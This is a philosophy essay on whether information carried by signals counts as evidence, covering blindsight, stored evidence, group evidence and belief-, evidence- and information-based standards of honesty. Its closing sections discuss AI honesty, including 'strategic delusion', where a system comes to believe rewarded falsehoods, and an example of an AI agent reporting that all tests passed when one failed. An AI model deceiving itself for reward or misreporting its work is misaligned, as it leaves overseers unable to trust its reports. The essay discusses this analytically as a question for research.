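A signal never carries just one piece of information. Any signal carrying the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. A ringing doorbell carries the information that the bell works and that someone has pressed the button. A belief, by contrast, has a particular content. If a signal carries so many pieces of information, it may seem arbitrary to call it evidence for one of them.

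But most evidence bears on many hypotheses. Fingerprints on a gun bear on who held it, whether he wore gloves and whether anyone has wiped it since. On the bare-information account, being evidence is a relation between a state and a proposition, so a state doesn't need a single content of its own. Scarantino accordingly describes a signal's content as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each possible state of the source, along with that state's resulting probability. For the low reading, the list has two entries. The probability that the tank is nearly empty rises by 2.8 bits to 0.68, and the probability that it isn't falls by 1.5 bits to 0.32.

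The objection is harder to answer when the same reading supports rival explanations. Before the driver sets off, the probability that the gauge will give a wrong reading is 0.05. Once it reads low, the probability that it is wrong is 45/140, or about 0.32. So the low reading is evidence both that the tank is nearly empty and that the gauge is wrong, although a low reading can't be wrong if the tank is nearly empty. This is not a contradiction, because both hypotheses become more probable when the reading eliminates what was by far the most probable outcome, a correct reading that wasn't low.

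Someone reasoning about the fuel, however, needs a premise, such as that the needle is near empty, and a list of probabilities doesn't supply one. Dretske thinks that belief supplies it. Seeing an apple in a bowl gives you information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it, and when you come to believe that it is an apple, you keep that piece of information and discard the rest. If he is right, information can support many propositions at once without anyone selecting one, but someone has to select one before reasoning from it.

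### Kim's objection

In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, Kim (1988) responds to Quine's suggestion that philosophers stop asking what justifies our beliefs and study how sensory stimulation produces them. Kim thinks we can't separate evidence from justification, because to be evidence for something is to make it more reasonable to believe. "A strictly nonnormative concept of evidence is not our concept of evidence," he writes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The bare-information account seems to offer such a nonnormative concept, since it explains why the rings are evidence of the tree's age in terms of how trees grow, without mentioning what anyone ought to believe.

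Its defenders can point to ordinary usage. Koplik spots were a sign of measles before anyone knew it, and Achinstein likewise says that a rash may be a sign or symptom of a disease even if the experts are unaware of the connection. These cases show that evidence doesn't depend on what people believe, but not that it is nonnormative. In the same passage, Achinstein says that the rash may be a good reason to believe the disease is present. Kim could agree and add that being a good reason for belief is what makes the rash evidence.

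A better reply starts from Kim's own requirement that a theory state the criteria for justified belief in purely descriptive terms. Someone who says that a belief is justified when there is "adequate evidence" for it meets this requirement only if she can explain adequate evidence without using other normative words. So there ought to be descriptive facts that make the needle's position a reason to think that the tank is nearly empty, and the obvious candidates are facts about how the needle's position varies with the fuel level. Kim also distinguishes the criteria for justified belief from the meaning of "justified". By the same reasoning, carrying information might be what makes something evidence without being what we mean by "evidence". Kim would then be right about the concept, but the bare-information account could still be right about what the concept applies to.

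For that to work, information would have to make beliefs reasonable, at least in favourable cases. Stegmann argues that it can. A rat that expects a shock when it hears the tone has some inductive support for its expectation, even though it knows nothing about probabilities, provided that the connection between tone and shock isn't an accident. But the rat hears the tone. When the car is in a locked garage, nobody can see the needle. Its position is still just as good a sign of how much fuel is in the tank, but it doesn't make anyone's belief more reasonable.

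## When information counts as someone's evidence

A person's blood pressure carries information about her health, but it gives her no reason to believe anything if nobody has measured it. Beddor uses this example to show that reliably indicating a fact isn't enough to make a state part of someone's evidence. The state must also meet an access condition. Perhaps the person must be conscious of the information, able to reason from it, able to retrieve it from memory, or in a position to know it. Or perhaps the information must affect what she does.

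These conditions usually occur together. A driver who stops at a red light is conscious of it, knows that it is red, can reason from that and remembers it a minute later. To compare the conditions, we need cases in which someone meets only some of them. The most studied is blindsight.

### What blindsight patients can do

Damage to the primary visual cortex, which receives most of the signals from the eyes, leaves people blind in the corresponding part of their visual field. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes patients who can nevertheless tell stimuli in the blind region apart when they have to choose between alternatives. They still say they are blind there and "just guessing". The method, called forced choice, comes from research on animals, which can't describe what they see.

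In *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007) tested DB, who lost the left half of his visual field after brain surgery in 1973. A faint striped patch appeared in one of two time intervals, and DB had to say which, so guessing would be right half the time. When the experimenters tested each side separately, he was right 87% of the time in his blind field and 50% in his sighted field. He reported some awareness of 80% of the patches in his blind field, describing it as "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen", but denied that this was anything like seeing.

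When the experimenters mixed the two sides at random, DB scored 84% in the blind field and 56% in the sighted field, which was not significantly better than chance. This time he reported no awareness of the patches in the blind field, although he had been told to report any awareness at all. If he was equally accurate for both intervals, he was about five times as likely (0.84/0.16) to answer "first" when the patch came first as when it came second. On the bare-information account, his answers were therefore good evidence of when the patch appeared. But according to Scientific American, DB had originally thought such guesses were completely random, and the early results astonished him. It is much less clear that he had any evidence before he learned the results.

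Only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show blindsight. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve patients did four forced-choice tasks and scored between 44% and 55%, no better than chance. Some researchers also doubt that blindsight is unconscious. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard and colleagues (2008) let a patient, GR, rate how clear her experience was instead of saying only whether she had seen something. Her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in both her blind and intact fields. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) describes the view that blindsight is weak conscious vision in people who are cautious about reporting it.

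The driver who misses her fuel gauge may be in a similar position. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) found that people who say they didn't notice an object are still, as a group, somewhat sensitive to its location, colour and shape. If GR is typical, we can't use real patients to test cleanly whether evidence must be conscious. We can still consider a hypothetical person with DB's accuracy and no experience of the patch, just as we stipulated that the driver has no belief about the needle.

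### Smithies's argument that only conscious perception justifies

Smithies, in *Perception and the External World*, holds that perception justifies beliefs about the world only if there is something it is like for the subject to have it. His argument from blindsight runs as follows:

1. If unconscious perception gives blindsight patients justification for beliefs about the blind field, then they are less than fully justified when they refrain from forming those beliefs.
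2. They do refrain.
3. They are fully justified in refraining.
4. So unconscious perception gives them no justification for those beliefs.

Smithies defends the third step by saying that these patients have something wrong with their vision, not with their thinking. We don't accuse them of ignoring their evidence, as we might accuse a juror who won't accept conclusive proof of innocence.

One might object that a person can have some evidence for a claim and still reasonably refrain from believing it. If a witness is right 84% of the time, you may reasonably hold off believing what she says, although her testimony should make you more confident of it. But Smithies could restate the argument in terms of confidence. A patient who thinks his guesses are random will be about 50% confident that the patch came first, and that seems reasonable too.

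A better objection is that the patients do have evidence but that something defeats it. DB knows that he is blind on his left, which gives him an excellent reason to distrust any hunch about what is there. Smithies replies that the patients' doubts are justified only because reflecting on their own minds doesn't reveal their unconscious perception. That seems compatible with the objection, since the absence of any visual experience could be what defeats the evidence. It would then be wrong to conclude that the patients had none.

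To remove the doubts, Smithies adapts Ned Block's imaginary case of the super-blindsighter, who has trained himself to guess what is in his blind field without anyone telling him to. In Smithies's version, the subject, Susan, doesn't need to prompt herself, and beliefs about her blind field simply come to her, as ours do when we look at things. The change matters because someone who prompts himself can notice each guess, check it and build up a track record. He could then reason that he is inclined to guess "cross", that his guesses are usually right, and so that there is probably a cross. Smithies accepts that this would justify the guesser's belief, but by inference from his own reliability.

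Susan has no track record to reason from, and Smithies thinks her beliefs are reliable but unjustified. He compares her to Laurence BonJour's Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the claim that he has this power. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and most people who hear the story feel that he shouldn't believe it.

But Norman's belief may be unjustified for some reason other than his lack of conscious experience. Ghijsen (2014), in *The Epistemic Puzzle of Perception*, suggests that we have an unconscious mechanism that tracks where our beliefs come from. A belief that pops into someone's head should strike him as coming from an untrustworthy source, which would defeat whatever justification it had. On this explanation, Susan's beliefs could be justified if her mechanism correctly identified them as coming from her eyes,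 even though she had no visual experience.

Smithies supports his verdict on Susan with Level Bridging, the principle that you have justification to believe p if and only if you have justification to believe that you have justification to believe p. In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* (2019), he explains why conscious perception satisfies the principle. If it seems to you that there is a cross, and nothing defeats this, you can tell by introspection that it seems so and work out that you have justification to believe there is one. Unconscious perception doesn't justify beliefs about itself in this way. If it justified beliefs about the world, Susan could be justified in believing "there is a cross, but I have no justification to believe that there is", which sounds absurd.

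The absurdity is real, but Level Bridging is open to dispute. Beddor describes someone who has compelling evidence for p until an epistemologist with a superb record wrongly tells her that she isn't justified in believing it. Given Level Bridging, the epistemologist's mistake would take away the justification that the other evidence provides. Beddor also doubts that we are always justified in believing that we have the experiences we do. Someone could be slightly irritated without being justified in thinking so, and a usually trustworthy oracle could mislead her about the extent of her visual field. If so, conscious states don't always justify beliefs about themselves, and the contrast with blindsight is less sharp than Smithies needs.

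Smithies says that if something perceptually seems to a patient to be so, even non-visually, this gives weak justification. DB's feeling of a finger pointing through the screen may qualify. If it does, he had some evidence in the set of trials where he scored 87%, and none in the set where he scored 84%. This will seem right to someone who thinks that evidence guides a person from within, but arbitrary to someone who thinks of it as a sign of the truth.

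### The case for unconscious evidence

Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn (2018), in *Unconscious Perceptual Justification*, begin with P.S., a patient who had no conscious experience of the left side of things after brain damage. John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed her pictures of houses in pairs, with flames coming from the left side of one house in each pair. She said the houses were the same and that it was silly to ask which she would rather live in, but when she had to choose, she picked the one without flames 75–80% of the time. Berger and colleagues think she saw the flames unconsciously, and that this justified her in believing the house was on fire.

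They suggest that something similar happens when you're on a train, feel that someone is watching you, and look up to meet a stranger's eye. If you had unconsciously seen the stranger looking at you, it would be odd to say your belief was no more rational than one caused by a bump on the head.

Berger and colleagues' main argument is a dilemma. If consciousness doesn't depend on what a state does in the mind, they say, it is a mystery why it should affect justification. They then consider two theories on which it does. On one, a perceptual state is conscious if you are aware of being in it, but adding the thought "I see red" doesn't seem to make seeing red a better reason to believe that something is red. On the other, global-workspace theory, a state is conscious if it is available for broadcast to the rest of the mind. They reply that this availability determines how much influence a state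 can have, whereas propositional justification depends on whether its influence would be rational. That can be settled even if the state never has any influence, just as a law against throwing bananas at the president applies even if nobody ever throws one.

Smithies can answer the first half, because he thinks that conscious states matter by justifying beliefs about themselves. This explanation is only as good as Level Bridging. The reply about global broadcast has a different problem. If a state can justify beliefs without being available to the rest of the mind, we need another reason to exclude a person's blood pressure. Berger and colleagues can say that blood pressure isn't a perceptual state, but they assume that unconscious perception belongs to the person as fully as conscious perception does. Someone who thinks that unconscious perception belongs only to the person's visual system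 will want an argument for that assumption.

It is also doubtful that P.S. had evidence without belief. Berger and colleagues themselves think the best explanation of her choices is that she unconsciously came to believe that one house was on fire. A defender of the belief requirement could then agree that she had evidence, but say she had it because of that belief.

### Affecting behaviour and being available to reasoning

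If information counted as someone's evidence whenever it influenced what she does, the information that led P.S. to choose the right house would count, but so would far too much else. Weiskrantz notes that the pupils of blindsight patients respond to the pattern and colour of stimuli in the blind field, even when the overall brightness stays the same. A patient doesn't have evidence of a striped patch just because her pupils change size.

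Different kinds of behaviour can also support conflicting conclusions about whether an animal has evidence. Weiskrantz describes an experiment by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig on monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could locate lights in their blind field very well. Cowey and Stoerig then used the sighted field to train them to press a particular panel when there was no light. When a light appeared in the blind field, the monkeys consistently pressed that panel. If information counts as evidence whenever it affects behaviour, the monkeys had evidence that there was a light, yet they responded as if there was none.

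The condition also leaves out evidence that people have but ignore. The driver's experience of the needle doesn't affect her driving, so she might later regret ignoring it.

A more plausible condition is that the subject can reason from the information, combining it with other things she accepts to reach new conclusions. One test is whether she can use it in an unfamiliar way. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) reports that GY, another well-studied patient, does well at ordinary forced-choice tasks in his blind field but can't reliably give the opposite of the right answer when asked to. This would be easy if he consciously saw the stimulus. Whatever GY has registered seems to push him towards one response without giving him a premise he can use freely in reasoning.

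DB's guesses differ from the perception behind them in that he knows he is inclined to say "first" and can reason from that fact. Before he learned his results, he had no idea how reliable this inclination was, so he was like someone who sees Koplik spots without knowing what they mean. Once he knows his results, the inclination gives him good evidence of when the patch appeared. This explains why it would be foolish for him to bet heavily on his guesses before learning his results but sensible to bet on them afterwards, although his vision hasn't changed. This explanation doesn't settle whether the perception itself was ever his evidence.

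### Stored and forgotten evidence

Richard Feldman holds that you have only the evidence you are thinking of, which excludes most of what you could reason from at any given moment. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, objects that you know your age even in a dreamless sleep, when you aren't thinking of any evidence for it. Feldman could reply by distinguishing actively knowing something from merely being disposed to know it. But Perrine points out that when we say someone knew something last night, we don't usually take it back on learning what she was or wasn't experiencing at the time.

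Kevin McCain's view is wider. He says that you have p available as evidence relevant to q if you are aware of p, or are disposed to bring it to mind when you reflect on whether q is true. This view excludes Sara's memory that it rained on 3 March when she was three, which she could recover only after years of therapy. Perrine thinks it excludes too much. Ray has published excellent studies that support a certain conclusion, but he is prejudiced, and when he thinks about why the conclusion is true, only his prejudices come to mind. He could still summarise the studies if anyone asked, so they are surely part of his evidence.

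A second version requires only that Ray be *able* to bring the studies to mind by reflecting. Hal poses a problem for it, because his mental disabilities prevent him from following a train of thought. He remembers visiting his sister in Nashville, and if you ask where she lives, he recalls the visits and tells you. He knows the answer even while thinking about something else, though he can't reflect on the question by himself. So Perrine considers a third version, on which it is enough that the person would be able to bring p to mind if something directed her attention to q. The information would have to be stored already; otherwise the condition would cover whatever she could find out by looking.

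Perrine's counterexample to this version is Emmett, a birdwatcher who sees a goldfinch in mountains where goldfinches don't normally live, and then takes a nap. While he sleeps, he still knows that he saw one. Perrine says Emmett doesn't need to have any other stored belief or experience that supports this. Emmett may be disposed to have it seem true to him when he wakes and thinks about it. But that disposition isn't itself a representation, so it isn't the kind of thing McCain counts as evidence.

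Forgotten evidence raises a similar problem. Sally and Sid both believe that broccoli is good for them. Sally read it in the science pages of the *New York Times* and Sid in the *National Enquirer*, and both have forgotten where. They can now recall the same things, but it is natural to say that only Sally's belief is justified. A condition based only on what a person can now bring to mind can't distinguish the two cases.

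E=K handles these cases better. If Sally and Emmett still know what they learned, it is part of their evidence. Sid presumably never knew that broccoli was good for him, so that isn't part of his. But E=K also makes each known proposition evidence for itself. Jessica Brown objects that if someone asks for your evidence that p, you can't properly answer "p". Simion, whose own account has the same consequence, replies that it also follows from the view that your evidence includes whatever you justifiably believe.

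Being retrievable is also not enough to make a belief evidence, since Clarence can bring his groundless belief that he will be president to mind whenever he likes. Feldman and McCain therefore say that evidence must be "epistemically acceptable" as well as available, but Perrine objects that they hardly explain what this means. If it means "justified", their account is circular, because evidentialists want to explain justification in terms of evidence.

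Beddor considers several conditions on what counts as someone's evidence and finds difficulties with all of them. Requiring that evidence be known doesn't help if knowing something consists partly in being justified in believing it. Another proposal is that evidence is whatever experience presents as true. But Erwin seems to see a red vase and has just heard that it is a white vase under a red light. This proposal would wrongly make the proposition that the vase is red part of his evidence, and he would be justified in believing it as easily as Clarence would. Requiring a reliably formed belief would count what Norman believes as part of his evidence, and perhaps what Erwin believes as part of his, since vision is generally reliable.

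Beddor doesn't conclude that the project is hopeless. James Joyce suggests that people have evidence to different degrees, so a proposition could be part of your evidence without being certain for you. We would then need to know what determines the degree. The circularity also matters only to those who want to explain justification in terms of evidence. Others can explain having evidence partly in terms of justification, by requiring that the information be available and that the subject be justified in accepting it.

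### Facts in plain view

Simion's claim that you can have evidence without attending to it follows from her view that evidence consists of knowledge indicators. A fact e is evidence for p for a subject S if and only if S is in a position to know e and

P(p | e) > P(p),

where P is the probability on S's total evidence. This needs a small repair. If e is already part of S's total evidence, its probability is 1, and conditioning on it again changes nothing. So we should take P to be the probability on the rest of her evidence.

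You are in a position to know a fact if people like you have a capacity for knowledge that could easily take it in. The fact must be of a kind that they can process, there must not be too much else to process at the same time, and it must be readily available in their surroundings. We ought to notice what is in the newspaper on the table, Simion says, but not what is in a letter under the doormat. (She meets Williamson's objection about facts one can't take in together by including only the most easily available of them.)

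"People like you" covers people with the same basic mental capacities, whatever their biases. So someone whose prejudice against women keeps him from believing a woman's testimony still has that testimony as evidence. But the phrase must cover fewer people in DB's case, because if it meant human beings in general, he would be in a position to know whatever a sighted person could see on his left. Simion admits it is hard to say exactly how to sort people into types. She also denies that Norman's clairvoyance gives him evidence, because he doesn't know that it is reliable, and she could say the same about DB before he learned his results.

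Simion illustrates how her view differs from E=K with a friendly detective who hears that John is a butler, that John is a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that witnesses saw the only butler of that description stabbing the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the last part, and he concludes that John is innocent. Simion says that E=K wrongly implies that he is justified. But if he knows that someone told him about the stabbing, E=K includes that fact in his evidence, and it strongly suggests that John is guilty. E=K has the implication Simion describes only if he blocks out the conversation as well.

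Simion distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to *come* to know it. If you would first have to open your eyes, turn round or go into another room, you are only in a position to come to know it. Suppose a driver suspects that she is low on fuel and tapes a card over the gauge to avoid worrying. She doesn't have the needle's position as evidence. She would have it if she were looking straight at the needle, even if she refused to accept what it showed.

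The first driver doesn't have the evidence, though it may seem unfair that she can avoid having it so easily. If we said that she had it, it would be hard to deny that people have the contents of their unopened letters as evidence. We can still blame her for avoiding the evidence, and Simion allows that people sometimes ought to find out what they are only in a position to come to know.

The harder case is a driver who leaves the fuel gauge uncovered but keeps her eyes fixed on the road to avoid seeing it clearly. Simion ranks facts by how easily the subject could take them in, and puts those in the centre of the visual field first. The driver could therefore change what evidence she has about the fuel by moving her eyes a few degrees. Simion has to draw a line between attending to something in view and turning to look at it, but for a fuel gauge the two take about the same time and effort.

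### Can something without beliefs have evidence?

DB and the drivers have beliefs, but a thermostat has none, and a woodlouse, which moves around until it finds somewhere damp, may have none either. Some philosophers would say that an organisation has no beliefs beyond those of its members. Whether things without beliefs can meet an access condition depends on what the condition requires.

| Access condition | Thermostat | Woodlouse without beliefs | Organisation without beliefs of its own |
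|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | no | if it has experiences | no, unless the organisation itself is conscious |
| Availability to reasoning | no | probably not | if its procedures can combine the information with other information |
| Retrievability from memory | only if it keeps a record | perhaps | yes, from its files |
| Being in a position to know | no | only if it can know without believing | only if it can know without believing |
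| Influence on behaviour | yes | yes | yes |

The entries for retrievability assume that a subject can retrieve something without bringing it to mind, whereas for McCain retrieving it means bringing it to mind. Simion's condition is demanding because it requires a capacity whose function is to produce knowledge. She says that a subject needn't have beliefs about what supports what, and need only treat one thing as a sign of another, just as someone can treat a cat as a friend without believing that it is one. But on her account, properly working capacities turn evidence into beliefs.

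Meeting an access condition may not be enough for having evidence. You have evidence when you stand in a relation to it that lets it bear on what it is reasonable for you to believe. If a thermostat can't believe anything, no belief can be reasonable or unreasonable for it. The temperature affects what it does, and we can call it faulty if it leaves the heating on in hot weather, but only in the sense that a lock or a kettle can be faulty. If a woodlouse feels the dryness of the air, it meets Smithies's condition on what can justify a belief, but it may still lack evidence because it has no beliefs to justify.

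Organisations are more difficult because we do call their conclusions reasonable or unreasonable. Suppose five regional offices of a car manufacturer have received complaints about the same brake part. No employee has seen more than one office's complaints, and nobody believes the part is defective. If the company has a system that routinely compares complaints and can stop production, it is natural to say the company has evidence of a defect. If the complaints are in five locked cabinets and no procedure would ever bring them together, it seems better to say the company could get such evidence. The verdicts differ because the combined complaints are available to the company's reasoning only in the first case, and neither verdict depends on what any employee believes.

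A defender of the belief requirement could reply that in the first case the company does believe that it has received the complaints. On Schwitzgebel's view, a company that used the complaints in deciding what to build, what to recall and what to tell its customers would show much of the behaviour characteristic of belief. The more freely an organisation can reason from a piece of information, the more plausible it is that the organisation has it as evidence, but the harder it is to deny that the organisation believes it.

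## Honesty measured by belief, by evidence and by information

Suppose the car manufacturer announces that its brakes are sound while complaints about the same part sit in five separate cabinets. If honesty means saying what one believes, we can't tell whether the announcement is honest until we know whether a company can have beliefs. If it means saying what one's evidence supports, we need to know whether scattered complaints count as the company's evidence. But anyone who read the complaints in all five cabinets could work out whether they make a defect likely.

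These questions correspond to three standards for an honest statement of a proposition p:

- On the belief standard, the speaker believes p.
- On the evidence standard, the evidence the speaker has adequately supports p.
- On the information standard, the information the speaker carries favours p.

Truthfulness is a separate demand. A statement of p is truthful if p is true, whatever the speaker's beliefs, evidence or information.

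In the information standard, "favours" should mean "makes more probable than not", relative to a stated background. If a driver has just filled her tank, a low reading on the gauge raises the probability that the tank is nearly empty from 0.001 to 0.02. If any increase in probability counted as favouring, she could meet the standard by saying that the tank was nearly empty, with a 98% chance of being wrong. "Adequately" requires more than "favours" does, and how much more depends on what is at stake.

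A philosopher who accepts the belief requirement can still distinguish the evidence standard from the belief standard, because a speaker who asserts p may believe her evidence without believing p.

### Cases that separate the standards

A football referee can't see whether a striker is offside, so he relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. The linesman wrongly signals offside, and the referee gives it. The referee's call is false, but he is honest whether honesty is measured by belief, by evidence or by information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate honesty from truthfulness.

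In another version, the linesmen are never wrong, but the referee thinks someone has bribed them. They correctly signal that a goal is onside, and he rules it offside. Friedl and colleagues call him honest, because he says what he believes. But the signal supports the opposite call, and so does his evidence unless he has good grounds for suspecting a bribe.

Careless speakers are often sincere too. Suppose a walker tells his friend that a mushroom is safe to eat because it looks like one he ate last year. The resemblance may make it 60% probable that the mushroom is safe, so his information supports what he says, but a 40% risk is too high for anyone to eat it. A shopkeeper who has read his accounts and convinced himself that he can pay his debts has even less excuse, because the accounts make it improbable that he can.

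People can also tell the truth while trying to lie. A host who wants a guest to stay says there are no more trains tonight, though he believes there is one at 11.40. He doesn't know that the railway has cancelled it.

In the remaining case, the speaker asserts something she doesn't believe, for good reasons. Lackey (2007) argues in *Norms of Assertion* that a person can properly assert something without knowing it. In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben quotes her example of Stella, a devout schoolteacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence against it is overwhelming, and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it.

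| Statement | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker have adequate evidence? | Does the speaker's information favour it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offside", from the referee whose linesman slips up | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Offside", from the referee who groundlessly suspects a bribe | yes | no | no | no |
| "That mushroom is safe" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "I can pay my debts" | yes | no | no | no |
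| "There are no more trains tonight" | no | no | no | yes |
| "Modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*" | no | yes | yes | yes |

How we judge the distracted driver depends on our theory of evidence. A passenger asks whether they have enough petrol, and she says "plenty" without looking down, because she dimly remembers filling the tank. She believes what she says, but her visual experience carries information to the contrary. On H=Pres, she may breach the evidence standard as well as the information standard. On E=K, we can criticise her only for answering without checking.

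The information standard isn't a good account of what we ordinarily mean by honesty. If the blindsight patient DB had said that a patch came second when the signals in his visual system favoured "first", calling him dishonest would have been perverse. But we can apply the standard to things that may have no beliefs.

### Asserting what one does not believe

Stella is dishonest by the belief standard, although most people who hear the story think she does nothing wrong. Lackey uses such cases to argue against the rule that one should assert only what one knows. She replaces it with a rule that permits asserting what it is reasonable to believe, which is close to the evidence standard.

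One reply is that Stella does believe in evolution. In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri told 150 people her story without saying outright that she lacked the belief. He asked whether, "at least on some level", she believed, knew or recognised that modern humans evolved, and 81% agreed to some extent. He also tested Lackey's case of Sebastian, a paediatrician who begins to doubt that vaccines are safe after his daughter is diagnosed with autism. Sebastian recognises that his doubt comes from grief and that all the evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism, so he tells a patient's parents that there is no link. Even when told that he didn't believe this, 80% of 50 people agreed that on some level he did.

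Tebben answers that Lackey stipulates that her characters lack the belief, and that people who reject the stipulation aren't judging her case. Turri's results also depend partly on his wording. When he included the phrase "at least on some level", 89% of people said that Sebastian believed or knew there was no link, compared with 73% when he left it out. Many of them may have had in mind something like thin belief, which is merely registering a proposition as true. If that is enough for honesty, the belief standard is much easier to meet than it seems.

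Another reply is that Stella speaks for her school, not herself. Schäfer (2024), in *It's not a lie if you're not intending to be deceptive*, prefers this reading because it preserves Stella's integrity, and argues that Lackey's definition of lying would otherwise make her a liar. But not everyone who asserts something in this way has an institution to speak for. Tebben describes Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will be full of sorrow, though he knows that the belief comes from his illness. In an earnest effort to be truthful, he considers his loving family and stable job and tells his wife that he has a happy future.

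Bruno's evidence supports what he says, but his wife may well conclude that he feels hopeful, and he doesn't. He would be more honest if he told her that he can't believe it himself but that everything he knows points to a happy future. The belief standard can explain what is missing from his original statement, while the evidence standard can do so only if we also consider what the listener will infer about the speaker.

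The evidence standard still requires people to be truthful about their own minds, as far as they can tell. If a pupil asks Stella whether she personally believes in evolution, she can't say yes, because she has excellent evidence that she doesn't.

Tebben concludes that Stella and Bruno know what they assert, on the grounds that knowledge requires commitment to a proposition, not belief in it. If he is right, E=K implies that Stella's evidence includes the proposition that humans evolved, even though she believes they didn't.

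### Lies told by groups

Lackey relies on belief when she discusses lies told by groups. In *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), she describes a philosophy department whose members jointly agree that Jane Smith is the best remaining applicant for their graduate programme. None of them believes this, but they think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. On a popular view, the department itself believes that Smith is the best, because its members have jointly accepted this as its position and it acts accordingly.

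Her objection uses a slightly fictionalised story about the tobacco company Philip Morris. The directors all believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer, but for financial reasons they openly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. If joint acceptance were enough for group belief, the company would believe its own advertising and so wouldn't be lying. Schwengerer replies in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (2022) that this argument isn't decisive.

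Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, explains Lackey's alternative, on which a group believes something when a significant percentage of its operative members do and their reasons, taken together, are coherent. Directors therefore can't change what their company believes by voting. But Lackey also holds that lying takes an intention to be deceptive, and Hyska thinks this requirement lets some groups avoid counting as liars. In one example, a journalist asks a drug company's spokesperson whether an opioid pill is safe even if someone crushes it. The spokesperson guesses that it is, but the directors know from confidential tests that it isn't. The company has asserted something it believes to be false, but on several theories of group intention it had no intention to deceive, even if an executive kept the spokesperson ignorant on purpose.

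The evidence standard doesn't require us to settle what either company believes or intends. The tobacco company has evidence that smoking is harmful, and the drug company has test results that its directors can use in their decisions. The car manufacturer is harder to judge because, if its five cabinets stay locked, its announcement breaches the information standard but perhaps not the evidence standard.

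In a 2020 discussion hosted by the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, Liam Kofi Bright disputed the importance of sincerity. Suppose a company forms opinions in a way that is bound to give bad results, and then a pill, or the trickster Anansi, makes it sincerely believe them. Bright thinks the process is just as bad as before, and that regulators should care more about the process than about sincerity. Kian Mintz-Woo objected that we often care what people believed even when the outcome is the same, as courts do when they consider a defendant's state of mind. Both seem right, but about different questions. Sincerity matters when we decide how much to blame the company, but a smoker deciding whether to rely on its advertisements should ask what evidence supports them.

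### Belief-based honesty for AI systems

A company that changes its beliefs to match its advertisements meets the belief standard without becoming any more trustworthy. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe the same loophole for AI systems. They call a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. If a false statement brings rewards, an honest system has an incentive to believe it. They call this "strategic delusion".

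They therefore recommend aiming for truthfulness. It leaves no such loophole, and we can check it without deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also consider it more demanding, because a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. A single true statement can still be dishonest, as with the host who is wrong about the trains, but someone who set out to deceive would rarely happen to say only true things.

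No system can be right about everything, so in practice Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement falls under this heading if the risk of its being false was unacceptably high and AI systems of the time ought to have been able to tell. For example, systems in 2021 sometimes repeated that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. On a belief-based definition, we can't call that dishonest until we know what the system believes. But if contemporary systems could have recognised that the claim was probably false, it was negligent whatever the system believed.

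This is closer to the evidence standard than the word "truthfulness" suggests. A statement can be unacceptably likely to be false and still turn out to be true, as the host's was. However, this test depends on what systems of that generation could recognise, whereas the evidence standard depends on the evidence the particular speaker has. A weak system with little information could therefore be negligent even if its statement fitted all the evidence it had.

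Belief-based definitions are still in use. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the time, in a setting that calls for faithful reporting. Suppose an AI agent runs a suite of software tests and reports that all of them passed when one failed. If the agent noted the failure in its recorded reasoning, this supports a finding of dishonesty. If there is no record of its judgement, the report is wrong but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". An invented reference that the agent judges to be real is not an honesty bug.

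These verdicts are reasonable if we want to know whether a system misreports its own judgement, which the MASK benchmark is also designed to measure. But someone deciding whether to release the software needs to know whether the agent's report fitted the test log it had. We can use the evidence standard to check this even when no record of the agent's reasoning exists.

### Grice's rule and the listener's stakes

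In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) defend honesty as a goal for AI and attribute strategic delusion and negligent falsehoods to too narrow a definition of honesty. On their account, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. They argue that in conversation this means following Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, that one should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires.

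Grice's more specific rules include "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". The first is weaker than the belief standard, because it only forbids saying what one disbelieves. The second is close to the evidence standard. Sebastian follows both rules, because he is in doubt. Stella follows the second and seems to break the first, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think she doesn't break it when she speaks as a teacher, because the lesson isn't about her opinions. She would break it if she said the same thing to a friend who wanted to know what she thought.

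Other rules cover relevance and giving enough information. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues show why honesty needs them with an example from Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, and she believes it on good evidence, but she went on a date with him the night before. Truthfulness and the three standards can't explain what is wrong with her answer, because they apply only to what she said, not to what she left out.

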